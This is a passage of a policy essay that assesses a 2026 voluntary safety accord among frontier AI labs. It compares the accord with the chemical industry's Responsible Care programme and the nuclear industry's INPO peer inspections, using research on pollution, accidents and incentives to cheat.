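Six well-known people signed a short text in front of the president, and some of them may feel bound by it. In the single-round game, a sense of obligation would stop a lab from hurrying alone if breaking the promise felt as bad as losing 2 points. But outsiders cannot tell how strong that feeling is. It probably also weakens once a signatory suspects that the others are cheating, and it may not pass to the next chief executive.

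Trump also said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Rugaber and colleagues do not report that either would have the power to demand documents or punish a company, and without such powers an overseer could do little more than complain. A complaint from the president can hurt a company, because he can attack it in public and the government is a large customer. But whether a company suffers might depend on whether it is in favour rather than on whether it kept its word, and a penalty so loosely tied to conduct deters very little. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, so Anthropic has some reason to doubt that keeping to the accord would protect it.

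Consumer protection law may give the accord more force than the president's phrase does. A company either has an outside auditor or it does not, so a false claim to have one would be much easier to prove than a failure to "prioritise" research. The FTC has brought cases of this type against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor. Zuckerberg said the idea was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, which would make it harder for Meta to argue that the promise had nothing to do with consumers. A company that hired a weak auditor and told the truth about it would still be safe from such a case.

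### After the signing

The criteria for auditors were still undefined when Desai wrote on 6 November, more than five weeks after the signing. It is unclear which auditors the six companies have appointed, or whether any audit under the accord had finished by early December 2026. Even a diligent company would have needed time, because an auditor has to agree on a scope and gather evidence before reporting.

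Anthropic may have the easiest task. Desai and Zuckerberg both describe the third layer as open to outside evaluators as well as auditors, so Anthropic could reasonably count its embedded evaluators towards its promise if they test its controls as well as its models. But it had committed to admitting them before it signed the accord. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, several of the accord's steps. This makes the accord's effect hard to measure, as with the 2023 commitments.

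The accord is also separate from the executive order of 2 June, which created a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The two could work well together, with the government examining the model and the auditor examining the company that built it. But the accord does not oblige labs to take part in the review, so a lab in a hurry could decline it.

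The accord contains one cautious sentence on legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." In 2023 the White House had called that year's commitments a first step towards binding obligations. This time the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The clearest move towards a law came from a signatory, Amodei, who proposed on 30 November that Congress require tests and audits.

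### A start, or a substitute for law

Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start," and Zuckerberg presented it as one the whole industry could accept. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in ways of making models safer. David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

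The best argument for starting this way is that the alternatives are slow, while six companies can hire auditors without waiting for Trump to change his mind about international cooperation. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement could bind Chinese developers and limit the speed of AI development, which the accord cannot do. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. "We're leading," he said, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). "Why would I want to do anything?" The two governments had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, and he seemed to think that was enough.

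This is a good reason to begin audits now, but it doesn't justify stopping there, as the critics mostly worry the companies and the government will. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to put the public at risk.

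Pascal's objection is more fundamental than Desai's, which better auditors would answer. Even an excellent auditor can only establish that a lab's controls work as the lab designed them. If every lab designs its controls for the pace it thinks it needs to keep up, all six could pass their audits and still be racing. An auditor could help enforce a common speed limit once the labs or a government had agreed on one. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

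## Safety pledges in the chemical and nuclear industries

American nuclear utilities began policing themselves after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and American chemical companies did the same after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Both programmes continue, but the nuclear one appears to have worked much better, mainly because its members had less to gain from cheating and more to lose.

### Responsible Care

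In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted it in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

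*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains why companies that had nothing to do with Bhopal wanted a common programme. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

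Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

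Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

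### Members compared with non-members

Some scholars expected embarrassment, new norms and shared know-how to improve the worst companies even without penalties. Others expected poor performers to join for the reputation and change little. King and Lenox tested both views with data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. They compared the members of Responsible Care, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with the other firms.

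The researchers could do this because American law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and scored the plant by comparing the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores.

The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, but they polluted more than firms of similar size in the same line of business. Membership was therefore a misleading sign of care. From 1990 members also improved more slowly than non-members, after King and Lenox allowed for differences in size, visibility and existing emissions. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8.

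King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time. This estimate of the effect of membership relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. It was still negative but no longer significant. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made its members worse, but more confident that it did not make them improve faster.

The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. From 1990, companies outside Responsible Care sped up their yearly cuts by about 11 percentage points, and members by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing critics' attention to non-members. Members' early emissions may also have looked worse than they were because members reported them more scrupulously.

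Economists later tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the plants in their sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year. But they also estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction, though a different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

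So the same programme may have reduced accidents while pollution got worse, possibly because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. AI labs may likewise find it easier to keep a pledge to prevent agents from escaping than a pledge not to race.

### What outside certification added

The association changed Responsible Care in the early 2000s. It responded to critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. From 2005 every member had to get outside certification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve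 its promise.

The evidence on certification is less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no statistically significant effect.

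These results do not rule out a modest benefit, and certification may have helped in ways that neither measure would show. A certifier who checks that a company has a management system may never check whether the company pollutes less. The White House accord also relies on outside audits and could fail in the same way.

### Inspections by fellow nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. An industry figure later said in the newsletter NEI Insight (1999) that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants.

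*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. In 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, roughly 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's recent yearly revenue. INPO inspected all 66 American nuclear sites every two years.

An INPO inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. Of the roughly 20 inspectors, about a third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 months to two years, and the rest were experts from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. They watched plant staff at work, tested operators in a simulator and examined maintenance, training and the response to earlier faults. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want managers to treat safety as ticking boxes.

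INPO then gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, which had last happened in the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

The public never saw the grades, so utilities could be candid with inspectors without alarming their neighbours. But an executive could not hide a poor grade from the other executives, whose opinion probably mattered most. The White House accord lacks this feature, since each AI company's audit reports go to its own board. The utilities' grades also put more pressure on executives than the anonymous grades in the pledge experiment put on students, because the executives keep meeting and can lose money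 over a bad grade.

Insurance gives nuclear utilities a financial reason to stay in INPO and earn good grades. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which may look at INPO's grades and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere. No utility had tried this by 2010, and *Changing Business as Usual* predicts that the insurer's board would quickly discuss dropping any utility that did.

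The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them, stands behind both. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but for years this peer pressure failed to make the owner do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the owner's plan to restart it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

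### How much credit INPO deserves

American nuclear plants became much safer after INPO's founding. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. The country has had no accident like Three Mile Island since. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, gives INPO much of the credit and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Nieh has a stake in that view, because he cites the industry's safety culture as a reason for the NRC to inspect plants less.

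INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. After Three Mile Island, utilities faced a regulatory backlash at the same time as INPO's first inspections, and they also learned from the accident itself. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry. INPO also depends on the NRC's power to close plants, and the NRC leaves some oversight of training to INPO, so even a perfect study might not be able to separate their effects.

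Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Massachusetts Institute of Technology research from 1998 modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Place says the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has sometimes criticized INPO's inspections as too lenient and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

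### How the AI labs compare

| | Chemical companies | Nuclear utilities | Frontier AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does one firm's accident harm the others?** | Yes, since few people tell the companies apart | Yes, even when the accident is abroad | Probably |
| **Do members compete directly?** | Some do | Hardly, since most served their own regions | Yes, for customers, staff and investors |
| **Can others observe the results?** | Yes, in a public register of toxic releases | Yes, through INPO's inspections and records of shutdowns | Only in part, mostly after an incident |
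| **Can a regulator act?** | On pollution, but not on a breach of the codes | Yes, it can close a plant | It can impose fines in California and the EU |

Shared harm gives labs a reason to make a pledge but not to keep it. Suppose each of five labs can take a precaution that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident at any of them would cost each lab $5 billion. A lab that takes the precaution alone saves an expected $50 million, less than the precaution costs. If all five take it, each saves about $250 million. But once the others have promised, a lab gains $50 million by breaking its word.

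Rivalry increases this temptation. If the precaution delays a product, and a lab that skips it can take $300 million of business from the others, cheating gains it $350 million instead of $50 million. A utility that serves its own region has few customers to take from other utilities, so a modestly higher insurance premium might be enough to keep it honest, whereas the lab would need a penalty seven times as large. A utility also loses little by explaining a safety improvement to its peers, but a lab that did so might help a rival catch up.

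When one company's failure harms a whole industry, its rivals can have a reason to keep the details secret. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. When damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. AI labs that feared for the whole industry's reputation might likewise prefer to keep a rival's failure quiet.

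Outsiders can also measure less of what AI labs do. King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Labs publish no comparable figures on shortened tests or attempted thefts of model weights. INPO's inspectors work with a few well-understood reactor designs, while safety researchers are still working out how to test AI models well.

In these respects AI resembles offshore oil more than nuclear power. *Changing Business as Usual* favoured a similar safety institute for oil companies but warned that their technology changed quickly, that they would hesitate to show inspectors trade secrets, and that they would need reassurance about antitrust law. Borrowing inspectors from competitors would be especially awkward for AI labs, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn about much more than its safety practices. Permanent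 staff or independent evaluators could do the inspections instead, but labs would lose some of the learning that INPO gets from exchanging experts.

The lack of a strong regulator may be easier to fix. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the September accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Trout, whose employer sells insurance for AI systems, proposes that the government require labs to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. Such an insurer could inspect labs and charge careless ones more, as the nuclear insurer does. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and the worst AI accidents might cost far more.

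Trout thinks that labs need not wait for a disaster before organising themselves, but the nuclear precedent gives this view limited support. From 1975 American law made all nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, yet they did not create INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island. The labs have had serious security incidents, but none has affected AI as much as Three Mile Island affected nuclear power. Waiting for such an event would be a poor plan, especially if the first one could be too large to recover from.

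It is not yet clear whether INPO can attract nuclear companies that are more like the AI labs. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Another of the nine, Oklo, which Altman has supported, hoped to join that year. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, so some may think it is too early to join. But they are also in a hurry and have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves, and they are entering the industry as the NRC plans to cut its own inspections.
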